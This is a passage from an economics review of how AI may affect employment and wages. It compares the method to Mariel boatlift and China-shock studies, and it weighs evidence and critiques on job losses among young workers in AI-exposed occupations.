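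Investment also restores less of the lost wages for workers who compete most directly with the newcomers. The number of dropouts in Miami grew by 18.4 percent and the number of other workers by about 4.8 percent. With an elasticity of substitution of 2 between the two groups, as in Peri and Yasenov's model, dropouts' wages stay about 4.3 percent lower even after capital has caught up, while other workers' wages are about 1.7 percent higher. The average wage is back to normal, but dropouts have recovered less than two fifths of what they lost. If their wages did return to normal by 1990, as Borjas found, something besides investment must have helped raise them, such as workers leaving Miami or firms changing their methods.

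Borjas counts a short window as one of the strengths of Card's study, because a few years after the shock researchers should be measuring an elasticity "not yet contaminated by labor market adjustments". Over longer periods, workers and firms move between cities and spread the effect across the country, which leaves a smaller difference between cities to measure. A short window therefore suits a study of how wages respond to extra labour when nothing else changes. But those adjustments are part of the answer if the question is how Miami's workers fared in the end.

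Card's data ran to 1985, five years after the boatlift, so it is too simple to say that firms had too little time to adjust. If firms had closed the gap in capital per worker at a rate of 20 percent a year, the average wage would have been 2.7 percent lower at first, 1.8 percent lower after two years and 1 percent lower after five. Card's early years are therefore closer to a test of the short-run prediction than his later years, which include a good deal of adjustment.

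### Effects that build up

The refugees were looking for work in Miami whatever firms did. An AI system has little effect on a firm's payroll until someone changes something, for example by giving a task to the software or deciding not to replace an employee who leaves. Suppose that AI will eventually reduce employment in some occupation by 10 percent, and that the effect after $t$ years is

$$E(t) = -10\,(1 - e^{-0.2t})$$

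At a rate of 0.2, firms complete about 18 percent of the remaining adjustment each year. The table compares this invented case to the effect of the Miami influx on the average wage, with both at the same rate of adjustment.

| Years since the shock | AI: effect on jobs by then, % | AI: average effect so far, % | Influx: effect on wages by then, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.7 |
| 2 | −3.3 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
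| 5 | −6.3 | −3.7 | −1.0 |
| 10 | −8.6 | −5.7 | −0.4 |

Many studies report one average effect for the whole period after the shock. With two years of data, that average is −1.8 percent, less than a fifth of the eventual effect. If the standard error is 1 point, the estimate will be statistically significant only about four times in ten. The latest estimate from an event study is closer to the eventual effect, but it is still only −3.3 percent.

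A researcher also can't easily work out the final effect from the early ones. Suppose three effects will eventually reach −4, −10 and −20 percent. If the smaller effects develop faster, all three can be at −3.3 percent after two years. After one year they would have been −2.3, −1.8 and −1.7 percent, which nobody could tell apart with ordinary survey noise. After ten years they would be −4.0, −8.6 and −11.9 percent.

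### What executives report

Firms' reports suggest that adjustment to AI has started slowly. *Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, uses surveys by central banks and a university of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. According to NBER's summary of the paper, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), 69 percent of the firms were using AI, but more than 90 percent of the executives said it had not affected their firm's employment over the previous three years. They expected it to cut employment by an average of 0.7 percent over the next three years. About two thirds of that cut would come from hiring fewer people, which is slow because a firm has to wait for people to leave.

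The curve in the table doesn't fit these answers, because it is steepest at the beginning. A better description might be that firms have to do two things, adopt AI and reorganise their work around it, and that the effect arrives only when they have done both. If firms complete each step at a rate of 0.2 a year, independently of the other, the effect becomes

$$E(t) = -10\,(1 - e^{-0.2t})^2$$

A short window is even more misleading when the effect starts slowly. The effect is −1.1 percent after two years and averages just −0.4 percent over those years, but it reaches −7.5 percent after ten years.

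The forecasts deserve some scepticism. American executives expected employment to fall by 1.2 percent, while American employees in a separate survey expected AI to raise employment at their firms by about 0.5 percent. The reports about the past are probably more reliable, but an executive may not recognise every effect of AI. For example, the head of a translation agency whose customers have started using chatbots might attribute the lost business to weak demand.

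In late 2025, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 financial executives, mostly at American companies, about AI (*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, 2026). Many firms used it, but few spent much. Median planned spending for 2026 was \$12,500 at firms with fewer than 500 workers and \$300,000, or \$258 per employee, at larger firms. More than half of the spending went on subscriptions, services and training.

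Half of the executives said AI would not replace any roles at their company, and 44 percent described roles it would replace. Weighted to represent the economy, their answers implied that AI would eliminate about 502,000 jobs in 2026, with a 95 percent interval from 262,000 to 741,000. That is less than 0.4 percent of the workforce, which Baslandze and colleagues say may be hard to detect in aggregate statistics. Large firms expected to cut jobs, while smaller firms expected to add a few.

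Only about 15 percent of the expected gain in revenue per worker came from additional capital. In the immigration model, by contrast, firms have to buy equipment before wages can recover. A firm can subscribe to a chatbot in an afternoon, but learning how to use it probably takes longer. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, from the newsletter aleximas, gives the example of a software developer who writes code twice as fast but still has to attend meetings and wait for colleagues to review the code. If writing code takes 40 percent of the developer's week, doubling its speed frees 20 percent of the week, and the firm needs fewer developers only if it can put that time to use. Training also takes time, and in a survey by the consulting firm BCG, only 36 percent of workers felt they had been properly trained to use AI.

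### The productivity J-curve and early job losses

Economists saw a similar delay with computers. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) explain part of it by how national accounts measure investment. Suppose a firm with 100 employees assigns 10 of them to redesign its work around a new technology for a year. The firm sells about 10 percent less, so its measured productivity falls. But those 10 employees have produced a better way of working, which the accounts do not record as investment. In later years the firm sells more, and the increase appears as higher productivity growth because the accounts left out the earlier investment. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low at first and too high later, which gives the curve its J shape.

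Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the size of this effect for American computer hardware and software. Counting the unrecorded investment would put total factor productivity, the output that measured labour and capital do not account for, 15.9 percent above the official figure for the end of 2017.

Baslandze and colleagues think something similar is happening with AI. The productivity gains that executives reported for 2025 were larger than their revenue and employment figures implied, but close to the gains implied for 2026. This would make sense if workers became more efficient before revenue rose. However, the 2026 figures were forecasts, and people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, which aleximas summarises, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20 percent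 faster. The trial was small and the tools have improved a lot since, but its result is a reason not to treat the gap in the executives' answers as proof of a lag.

A few more months of data can change the conclusion, as they did for the newsletter. The first version of its assessment said that productivity gains from AI were not yet visible in national statistics. In March 2026, after the US government had revised its figures, the newsletter said the gains were starting to show. By then, American output per hour was 2.2 percent above the Congressional Budget Office's pre-pandemic forecast, according to a calculation by the economist Jason Furman. National figures can't separate the effects of AI from those of everything else that has happened since 2020, but a study that ended a year earlier would have missed the change.

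The J-curve describes productivity, and it could bias a short-window estimate of job losses in either direction. A short window will understate the eventual losses if firms need extra staff while they reorganise, and overstate them if firms cut staff during the disruption and hire again later. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, found the second pattern in American manufacturing, using detailed data for 2017 and 2021 that they collected with the Census Bureau. Firms that used AI in production became less productive at first. They also had more unfinished goods in their factories, bought more robots and shed workers, so the early productivity losses were real and not just a problem of measurement. Over time, the early adopters that survived this period grew faster on average.

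An invented case shows how far off an early estimate could be. Suppose that firms make job cuts worth 6 percent of employment quickly, while new tasks and lower prices slowly create jobs worth 5 percent:

$$E(t) = -6\,(1 - e^{-t}) + 5\,(1 - e^{-0.2t})$$

Employment is 3.5 percent lower after two years, 1.7 percent lower after ten, and 1 percent lower in the long run. Averaging over the first two years would give an estimate of −2.5 percent, two and a half times the long-run effect.

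For the AI systems that offices now use, a short observation window seems more likely to understate job losses than to overstate them. Most executives see no effect on jobs so far but, on average, expect cuts later. Baslandze and colleagues also found that the firms with the largest gains in revenue per worker tended to use AI to develop products and reach customers, which did not lead to sizable job cuts. Firms that wanted to save labour did expect cuts, and the researchers describe labour-saving uses as still at an early stage. The factories McElheran studied adopted AI before ChatGPT existed and were also buying robots. Their early job losses gave way to growth, but this may be a poor guide to how an insurance company or a law firm will adjust.

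### The China trade shock

The best evidence on how long adjustment can take comes from the rapid growth of Chinese imports in the 1990s and 2000s, which economists call the China shock. Researchers compared American local labour markets that specialised in the goods China began to export, such as furniture, toys and clothing, with markets that did not. AI researchers compare more and less exposed occupations in a similar way. Most economists had expected workers to move to other industries and regions, which would have spread the effect thinly across the country.

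In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) found that employment rates and income per person were still lower in 2019 in places that had faced more import competition. The shock reduced the share of working-age Americans with manufacturing jobs by 1.54 percentage points between 2000 and 2019, which was 55 percent of the total decline in that share.

Import competition stopped intensifying in 2010. With data up to 2019, the researchers could see how places adjusted over the following nine years. A study that ended in 2007 could not have shown whether the damage was temporary.

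Tracking places gave a different result from tracking people. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau records to follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019. After 2010, the exposed places gained more than enough jobs outside manufacturing to replace the ones they had lost, but the workers who had been in manufacturing at the start did not recover on average. These workers were more likely to stop working or take lower-paid jobs, and less likely to find work in another area. Many of the new jobs were in services such as shops, restaurants and schools, and often went to people entering work for the first time.

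This seems to contradict the earlier finding that employment rates stayed low, but the two studies divide employment by different populations. Suppose a town has 1,000 working-age residents and 700 jobs, and twenty years later it has 1,060 residents and 720 jobs. Employment has risen from 70 to 72 percent of the original population but fallen to 68 percent of the current one. The exposed places kept more of their older manufacturing workers than one would expect after such a shock, and many of those workers no longer had jobs.

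A study of AI could have the same problem. After ten years, employment in an occupation or city may have recovered even though the people who lost their jobs are still worse off, and the study could miss that lasting harm unless it follows those people.

The damage from AI may not last as long as the damage from Chinese imports, because AI affects different workers. In the Economic Innovation Group podcast *AI Shock vs the China Shock* (2026), the economist Adam Ozimek argues that the lasting harm from Chinese imports fell mainly on workers and places with little education. Of the roughly six million workers most exposed in 1991, about 60 percent had no more than a high-school diploma. The lowest-paid third suffered long-term earnings losses, while the most skilled generally recovered. San Jose and Raleigh were among the most exposed cities and still did well. Programmers who lose work to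 AI may therefore find new jobs faster than furniture makers did. Clerical workers may have a harder time, and clerical jobs were the ones that executives in Baslandze's survey most often expected AI to replace.

### When the treatment keeps changing

Import competition from China levelled off, but AI is still improving. A longer window therefore shows how firms adjust to the old systems and how they respond to new ones, all mixed together. Write $\Delta A_s$ for the eventual effect on jobs of the capabilities that arrive in year $s$, and $g(k)$ for the share of the adjustment that firms have completed $k$ years after a capability arrives. Then

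$$E(t) = \sum_{s \le t} \Delta A_s\, g(t-s)$$

Researchers observe only the total on the left. Suppose that employment in an occupation is 1.8 percent lower after one year, 3.3 percent lower after two and 4.5 percent lower after three. Firms might be adjusting slowly to a single system that will eventually cut employment by 10 percent. Or they might be responding immediately to a series of improvements, the first of which cut employment by 1.8 percent, the second by another 1.5 percentage points and the third by another 1.2. Both explanations fit the data equally well. But if AI stopped improving after the third year, employment would keep falling until it was 10 percent lower in the first case, and would stay 4.5 percent lower in the second.

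Older data are a limited guide to the effects of current AI systems because the systems, and the ways people use them, change quickly. Even at the slower of the two growth rates that Frank and colleagues give, the length of the tasks that leading models can complete grows about elevenfold in two years. Yin and Ogut's employment figures, for instance, end in 2024, when most people who used AI at work typed questions into a chatbot. By 2026 many were using agents, which carry out long series of steps with little supervision. In March 2026, aleximas still thought it was too early for the effects of agents such as Claude Code to show up in the statistics.

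If a study finds no effect in data from 2023 and 2024, chatbots may have little effect on employment, or firms may not yet have reorganised around them. More years of data would help to distinguish these explanations only if the researcher could also remove the effect of the agents that arrived in the meantime. Under either explanation, we can infer little from the result about what agents will do. The executives' forecasts have a similar weakness, because the executives made them around the end of 2025, before seeing most of what agents could do in 2026.

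### The cost of waiting

Longer windows can capture slow effects that short ones miss, but they also let in more unrelated events. Borjas ended the main wage analysis with the 1993 survey to exclude a second influx of Cubans in 1994 and 1995. Dropouts' wages in Miami fell sharply again in 1995. Comparing 1979 with 1995 would have measured the effect of both influxes, along with whatever else had happened to Miami in those sixteen years. Ozimek points out that the China shock also overlapped with other events, including a rise in energy prices and a housing bubble.

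The best length for a window depends on how fast the effect grows compared with the noise. Return to the first AI example, and suppose that unrelated events push the exposed and comparison occupations apart by a random amount each year, with a standard deviation of 1 percent. If these amounts are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{t}$ percent after $t$ years. The ratio of the effect to this noise, ignoring the minus sign, is

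$$R(t) = \frac{10\,(1 - e^{-0.2t})}{\sqrt{t}}$$

In this example, the signal-to-noise ratio is 2.3 after two years, peaks at about 2.9 after six, then falls to 2.7 after ten and 2.2 after twenty. Waiting from the second year to the sixth makes the effect somewhat easier to detect and raises the share of the long-run effect that a study can measure from 33 to 70 percent. After that, each extra year brings the estimate closer to the long-run effect but makes it harder to attribute to AI.

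Firm closures can also distort a long study. Suppose 100 firms with 100 workers each adopt AI. Ten close, and the other 90 grow to 105 workers each. A study of only the surviving firms would find that employment rose by 5 percent. Across all 100 firms, employment fell by 5.5 percent, from 10,000 workers to 9,450. The faster growth that McElheran and colleagues found among early adopters applies to those that survived the difficult first years, so researchers cannot treat it as the average result of adopting AI.

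The most serious problem for AI research may be that the comparison group starts using AI too. According to NBER, 78 percent of American firms were already using it by the time of the four-country survey. The firms that still don't use AI are likely to be unusual, since older and less productive firms adopt it less often. Each year of waiting leaves fewer firms to compare with, and those that remain are less like the adopters.

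Late adoption can even make a growing effect look like a recovery. Suppose that one group of firms adopts AI now and another does so three years later, and that in both groups employment follows the first AI curve towards −10 percent. From the third year on, the difference between the groups is

$$-10\,(e^{0.6} - 1)\,e^{-0.2t}$$

The estimated effect is −4.5 percent after three years, −3.0 percent after five and −1.1 percent after ten. By then, employment is 8.6 percent lower among early adopters and 7.5 percent lower among late adopters than it would have been without AI.

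## Comparing occupations more and less exposed to AI

The best-known AI study that follows the boatlift study's logic compares young workers in exposed occupations with young workers in other occupations. By June 2026, young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others since ChatGPT's release. Other studies that compare occupations find fewer job advertisements in exposed occupations, but their results differ on whether pay there has fallen or risen. Critics argue that the exposed occupations were declining before ChatGPT's release, which would violate the assumption that both groups would have followed parallel trends without AI.

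### Young workers in payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. Its main sample follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, whereas Borjas had about twenty men a year. The paper uses the 2023 task ratings to sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, and tracks employment in each group by age.

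Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed occupations had 89 at the end. If they had kept pace with the others, they would have had 110. The ratio is

$$\frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.81$$

which leaves a gap of 19 percent. With data to July 2025, the same calculation gave 15 percent. Earlier versions of the paper reported gaps of 13 and then 16 percent, but those came from a regression that adjusted for shocks to each firm, so they are not comparable with the 19 percent.

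Almost half of the gap comes from growth in the comparison group. The two exposed groups employed about 57 percent of these young workers in 2022, so the change in their total employment was roughly

$$0.57 \times (-11\%) + 0.43 \times 10\% \approx -2\%$$

The 19 percent is therefore a relative effect, and it is far larger than the overall loss of jobs among the young. Part of it may come from young people taking less exposed jobs instead. Across all ages, employment in the sample grew by 6 percent overall and by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

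Experienced workers show no comparable gap. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent. This is evidence against some rival explanations, such as a collapse in demand for software, which should have put older programmers out of work too. The gap among young workers opened because firms hired fewer of them. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell in both more and less exposed occupations, and by at least as much in the most exposed ones.

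The most direct sign that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Using data on conversations with Claude, Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguished delegation, where people hand a task over to Claude, from collaboration, where they work on it with Claude's help. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was 9.8 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in delegation, but did not vary significantly with collaboration. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern. However, the usage data are from 2025, more than two years after the shock, so they may partly reflect how firms responded to it. The economists say all of these findings are descriptive and do not estimate AI's causal effect.

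### Job advertisements

If firms are hiring fewer people, they should also be advertising fewer jobs. In *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, a World Bank working paper, Liu, Wang and Yu (2025) studied 285 million American job advertisements from 2018 to mid-2025. They scored occupations by how likely AI is to replace the workers, and compared occupations with similar exposure but different replacement scores. This distinction is useful because two occupations can be equally exposed even if AI mostly assists workers in one and could replace them in the other.

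After ChatGPT's release, job advertisements in the half of occupations with higher replacement scores fell by an average of 12 percent relative to the other half. The estimated fall grew from 6 percent in the first year to 18 percent by the third, although the data cover only part of that year. The fall was larger for jobs that required no advanced degree (18 percent) or little experience (20 percent), and reached 40 percent in administrative support.

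*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found no significant fall in job advertisements, using data from the same supplier, Lightcast. The study compared 85 broad occupation groups by overall exposure to AI from 2021 to early 2025. Its estimate implies that a difference in exposure as large as that between construction and computing reduced advertisements by about 6 percent, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 16.5 percent to a rise of 6 percent. That interval includes the 12 percent fall that Liu and colleagues found, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

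Hartley and colleagues did find a large and significant fall when they switched to an exposure score based on use of Claude. They are reluctant to attribute the fall to AI, because firms that already need to cut labour costs may be the keenest to use AI.

*The Uneven Impacts of Generative AI on Labor Demand Across Countries*, a follow-up by Yu and Huang covering 84 countries, adjusted for differences in how sensitive occupations are to monetary policy. With this adjustment, the relative fall in high-income countries was 5.8 percent, about half the American estimate, and it also grew over time. Interest rates may account for some of the difference between the estimates, but the two studies also cover different countries and years.

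### Lower pay or higher pay

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) uses a government survey of employers to compare occupations within industries such as finance, information and professional services. By 2025, the median hourly wage in highly exposed occupations (the 90th percentile of exposure) had fallen by 4.9 percent relative to barely exposed ones (the 10th percentile), with no detectable change in employment. In a second dataset, built from online professional profiles, starting wages in exposed occupations had fallen by 10.8 percent by the first half of 2026, with the largest falls in junior positions.

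*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) found that average weekly earnings in exposed occupations rose by \$89, in 2010 prices, and unemployment hardly changed. The study used the Current Population Survey, as Card did, with data from 2010 to August 2025. Its method, synthetic difference-in-differences, weights the comparison occupations as a synthetic control does, and also gives more weight to the earlier months that best predict later ones.

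Part of the \$89 may come from a change in how the survey records high earnings. Until April 2024, the published data listed anyone who earned more than \$2,884 a week as earning exactly that amount. Since then, they have listed such people as earning the average for the top 3 percent of earners. Recorded pay therefore jumped for highly paid workers, who are probably more common in exposed occupations. If the jump is $D$ dollars per affected worker, and $p_T$ and $p_C$ are the shares of such workers in the treated and comparison occupations, the change creates a false effect of

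$$(p_T - p_C)\,D$$

If $D$ were \$1,000 in 2010 prices, a difference of 8.9 percentage points between the two shares would produce the whole \$89. The true contribution may be much smaller, but Chen and colleagues found that earnings in exposed occupations rose most sharply in 2024 and 2025. Ending the data in March 2024 would show how much the recording change matters. The change would not affect the median wages that Azar and colleagues used, because raising the highest recorded salaries does not change the median.

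The two studies also use different comparison groups. Chen and colleagues compared the more exposed half of all occupations with the less exposed half, so they were largely comparing office workers with manual and service workers. A few good years for finance or software firms would raise the estimate from this comparison. Azar and colleagues compared occupations in the same industry and year, which removes the effect of anything that changes pay throughout the industry.

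Average pay can also rise just because fewer young people are starting work. Suppose a tenth of an occupation's workers are juniors who earn half as much as everyone else. If a fifth of the juniors leave and firms do not replace them, average pay rises by about 1 percent without anyone getting a raise. Starting wages avoid this problem because they cover only new hires, and they should respond sooner than the pay of existing staff.

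The payroll records don't support a large fall or a large rise in pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations, and no clear link between exposure and starting pay among young hires. Base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs. Azar and colleagues' starting wages are mostly a data company's estimates, although wages taken directly from job advertisements also fell, by 8.7 percent. Their result from the employer survey depends on how they weight occupations. For the same difference in exposure, the average fall since 2023 is 4.6 percent with their preferred weights, but only about 1.3 percent without the weights that make exposed and less exposed occupations more alike.

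A small relative fall in pay seems more likely than a rise. One possible reason is that workers have fewer other jobs to go to, which gives employers less reason to raise pay. Azar and colleagues found that direct moves from one employer to another fell by 29 percent in highly exposed jobs, relative to barely exposed ones.

### Whether the decline began before ChatGPT

All these estimates assume that exposed and less exposed occupations would have followed parallel trends without AI. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that they were already diverging. Both economists work for Google, which develops AI, but anyone with access to the same job advertisements can check their main finding. Advertisements in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates, and fell sharply for the rest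 of the year.

They also doubt that firms could have replaced junior staff so quickly. Almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. Companies could not build ChatGPT into their own software until March of that year, and OpenAI launched a business version only in August. At the end of 2023, fewer than 10 percent of large American businesses planned to use AI in producing goods or services within six months. This is a strong objection to blaming AI for the early decline, but it is much less relevant to what happened after 2024.

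Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that a general hiring slowdown would seem to hit only the young. Imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, in which firms hire and dismiss nobody for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Every older group loses some people to the next group up and gains the same number from the one below. Experienced workers would then show no gap even if firms had stopped hiring at all ages, so they are a poor check for this kind of shock. Consistent with this explanation, Iscenko and Curto Millet found that advertisements for junior and senior positions in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

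The early rise in unemployment risk that Frank and colleagues found fits this timing. Their finding contradicts the payroll study less directly than it seems to, because it is based on unemployment insurance claims. A graduate who never gets a first job usually cannot claim, so a fall in hiring could do a lot of harm without affecting this measure.

They therefore also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The graduating classes of 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of the most exposed jobs than earlier classes had at the same stage. This shortfall began before November 2022 and changed little when ChatGPT came out that month. These graduates were also less likely to get highly paid jobs, whether or not the jobs were exposed, which suggests that the job market was weak for graduates in general.

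Besides interest rates, Frank and colleagues list three possible causes. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. A 2022 tax change made firms deduct the cost of software development, including developers' salaries, over five years instead of all at once. Remote work had also changed the jobs in which many people start their careers. The researchers do not try to decide between these causes. They argue that, before ChatGPT, each was already affecting the occupations that score highest on exposure.

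### The Stanford economists' replies

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the two groups of occupations were not on parallel paths before ChatGPT. Using a sample of firms that goes back to 2018, they compared young workers' employment in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, employment in the most exposed fifth rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, because people with office jobs were better protected in the pandemic. That gain was gone by November 2022, and relative employment has since fallen to about 17 points below its 2018–19 level. They argue that if the decline had only been the end of a pandemic boom, it should have stopped in late 2022.

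This is a good answer to the claim that exposed occupations were simply returning to normal. But in the same figures, the decline did not speed up after ChatGPT's release. Exposed occupations lost 13 points between mid-2020 and November 2022, or about 0.45 points a month, and 17 points from then to June 2026, or about 0.4 points a month. A researcher who expected the earlier trend to continue would conclude that AI had no effect, while one who expected it to stop at the old level would conclude that AI, or something else that began around the same time, caused the 17-point loss. Data from before the release can't show which expectation is right.

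The economists also added controls to test rival explanations. The table shows the change in young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Controls | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) | −17.4 (3.8) |
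| Remote work | −15.2 (4.6) | −18.5 (4.7) |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
| All three | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

Controlling for interest rates makes almost no difference, but the control is weak. It uses estimates of how occupations responded to interest rates before 2020, and those estimates mostly reflect goods-producing industries, such as construction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that it may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that about 38 percent of the most exposed workers are in information, finance and professional services, compared with less than 2 percent of the least exposed. A better argument against interest rates as the explanation is that they stopped rising and then fell while the gap kept growing.

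Education is a more serious problem, because controlling for it cuts the estimate by half or more and leaves it statistically insignificant at the 5 percent level. The control removes part of AI's effect if AI mainly replaces the knowledge that people learn in college, but it removes a bias if something else, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, has hurt recent graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without it as a range. That range is hard to narrow with these data, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates. Among occupations with few graduates, young people still did worse in the more exposed ones, so education can't be the whole explanation.

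The gap is also smaller in national data. In the American Community Survey, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 2.2 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024, with a 95 percent interval from −5.5 to +1.1. The comparable fall in the payroll data was 13.2 points. The two sources agree closely for information, finance and professional services, but in education, health and public administration, exposed occupations did much better in the survey than in the payroll data. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explains some of the difference. Young people may also have found exposed jobs in firms outside the payroll sample, which over-represents large firms and includes only firms that survived throughout the period.

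Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that estimates which adjust for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices. Earlier versions of the paper had emphasised these estimates. A fall in young workers' employment within information, finance and professional services now seems well established, but its size across the whole economy still seems uncertain.

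### Comparison with past downturns

If young workers in exposed jobs also fell behind in earlier recessions, a new technology isn't needed to explain the recent pattern. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with government employment records. They classified industries by exposure, measured how workers aged 22 to 24 fared relative to those aged 35 to 44, and compared the results for exposed industries with those for others. The table shows the changes in employment for 21 states, converted here from logarithms to percentages.

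| | 2000 to early 2004 | 2007 to early 2011 | 2021–22 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10.2 | −22.8 | −13.3 |
| Young, other industries | +6.4 | −8.6 | +8.5 |
| Older, exposed industries | −6.6 | −7.4 | +2.3 |
| Older, other industries | −6.3 | −9.6 | +7.1 |
| Relative change for the young in exposed industries | −15.5 | −17.6 | −16.3 |

The relative decline is almost the same in all three periods, although ChatGPT did not exist in the first two. The other rows differ. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in the earlier downturns, but this time their employment rose slightly, by an amount not statistically distinguishable from zero. Employment of young workers in exposed industries fell roughly as it would in a recession, even though employment elsewhere was growing.

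That gap is unusual compared with earlier periods. Meng and Chen repeated the calculation for 30 overlapping three-year periods between 2004 and 2019 that avoided the recession, and 95 percent of the results lay between roughly −8 and +9 percent. They also reassigned the exposure scores at random to see how often a gap as large as the recent one would appear by chance. It appeared in about 0.2 percent of trials when they shuffled scores across all industries, but in about 12 percent when they shuffled only within broad sectors, so the gap is not clearly unusual when compared within sectors. A slump in information and finance could produce this result, but so could AI, because firms in those sectors were among the first to use it.

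Their records also complicate the finding that the gap comes from reduced hiring. If the calculation includes only people who stayed until the end of the quarter in which they were hired, lower hiring accounts for about 60 percent of the net decline from hires and departures. If it includes everyone hired, even for a few weeks, lower hiring accounts for only about 20 percent. Both figures are valid, because very short jobs add a hire and a departure without changing employment at the end of the quarter.

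Hiring rates fit Iscenko and Curto Millet's argument. Relative to other industries, hires per existing worker in exposed industries held up slightly better among young workers than among older ones. This is partly because a fall in young employment raises the hiring rate for any given number of hires. But young people change jobs often and depend on new hiring, so firms can cut hiring by the same percentage at every age and still lose mostly young workers.

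### What a widening gap shows

The gap of 15 percent in July 2025 and 19 percent in June 2026 seems to fit the idea that AI's effect builds up as firms reorganise. A much simpler process would produce nearly the same numbers. Suppose that everyone enters an exposed occupation at 22 and leaves the youngest age group on turning 26, and that from November 2022 firms hire a constant $x$ percent fewer people than they otherwise would. Each month, a smaller group of entrants replaces one forty-eighth of the age group, so after $m$ months the gap is

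$$\text{gap} = x \cdot \frac{m}{48} \qquad \text{for } m \le 48$$

With $x$ equal to 22 percent, the gap is 14.7 percent after 32 months, in July 2025, and 19.7 percent after 43 months, in June 2026. The gap can therefore widen for four years after firms cut hiring once and hold it at the lower level, even if AI doesn't improve and firms find no new uses for it. The formula would also apply if the cause were a tax change or a lasting move to remote work.

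Because the gap has kept widening, a temporary drop in hiring can't explain it on its own. If hiring had collapsed in 2022 and recovered a year later, the gap would have stopped growing in 2023. It would also have started to close by 2026, as the missing entrants began to turn 26. Either whatever reduced the hiring of young people in exposed occupations lasted, or something else replaced it. AI fits this pattern better than pandemic over-hiring or the first interest-rate increases do.

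A short study window can also be misleading. In the Current Population Survey, Meng and Chen found a relative fall in young workers' employment in exposed occupations of about 2 percent for November 2022 to June 2025 and about 12 percent for July 2025 to September 2026. A study that stopped in mid-2025 would have reported no effect, although it could only have reliably detected a fall of about 11 percent or more. The later estimate depends on the weighting. It shrinks to 2 percent and is no longer statistically significant when every combination of occupation, state and month counts equally instead of being weighted to add up to national totals.

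The length of the tracking window can also make an effect appear where there is none. Frank and colleagues first tracked earlier classes of graduates for up to three years, but the 2023 and 2024 classes for much less time. In that comparison, 2023 and 2024 graduates who went into exposed jobs appeared to have taken longer to find them than their classmates, the reverse of the pattern in earlier classes. When they counted only jobs that started within about a year of graduation, the 2023 graduates in exposed jobs had found work faster than their classmates, as in earlier classes.

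Another year or two of payroll data will help to show whether firms cut hiring once or are cutting it further each year. If they cut it once, the gap among 22- to 25-year-olds should stop widening around the end of 2026. If they are giving more entry-level work to AI each year, the gap should keep growing. In either case, a gap should gradually appear among 26- to 30-year-olds, unless people who missed out on exposed jobs at 22 enter them later. But a growing gap could have causes other than AI, because exposed occupations also differ from the others in education, industry and ease of remote work. To separate the effect of AI from the effects of these differences, researchers need to know which firms use it. A Danish study used this information to test whether employers that adopted AI accounted for the decline in early-career jobs.

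## Comparing firms and workers that adopted AI with those that did not

Two firms with identical staff get the same exposure score, even if one uses AI every day and the other has banned it. Some researchers therefore compare firms and workers by adoption, meaning their actual use of AI. If AI is why firms hire fewer young people, that hiring should have fallen most at firms that use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not check this because the firms in their payroll records are anonymous.

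Adoption has a drawback of its own. Miami did not choose the boatlift, but firms choose AI, and their reasons may also affect how many people they hire. In the notation used for Miami, with $D = 1$ now standing for adopters, the difference-in-differences estimate is

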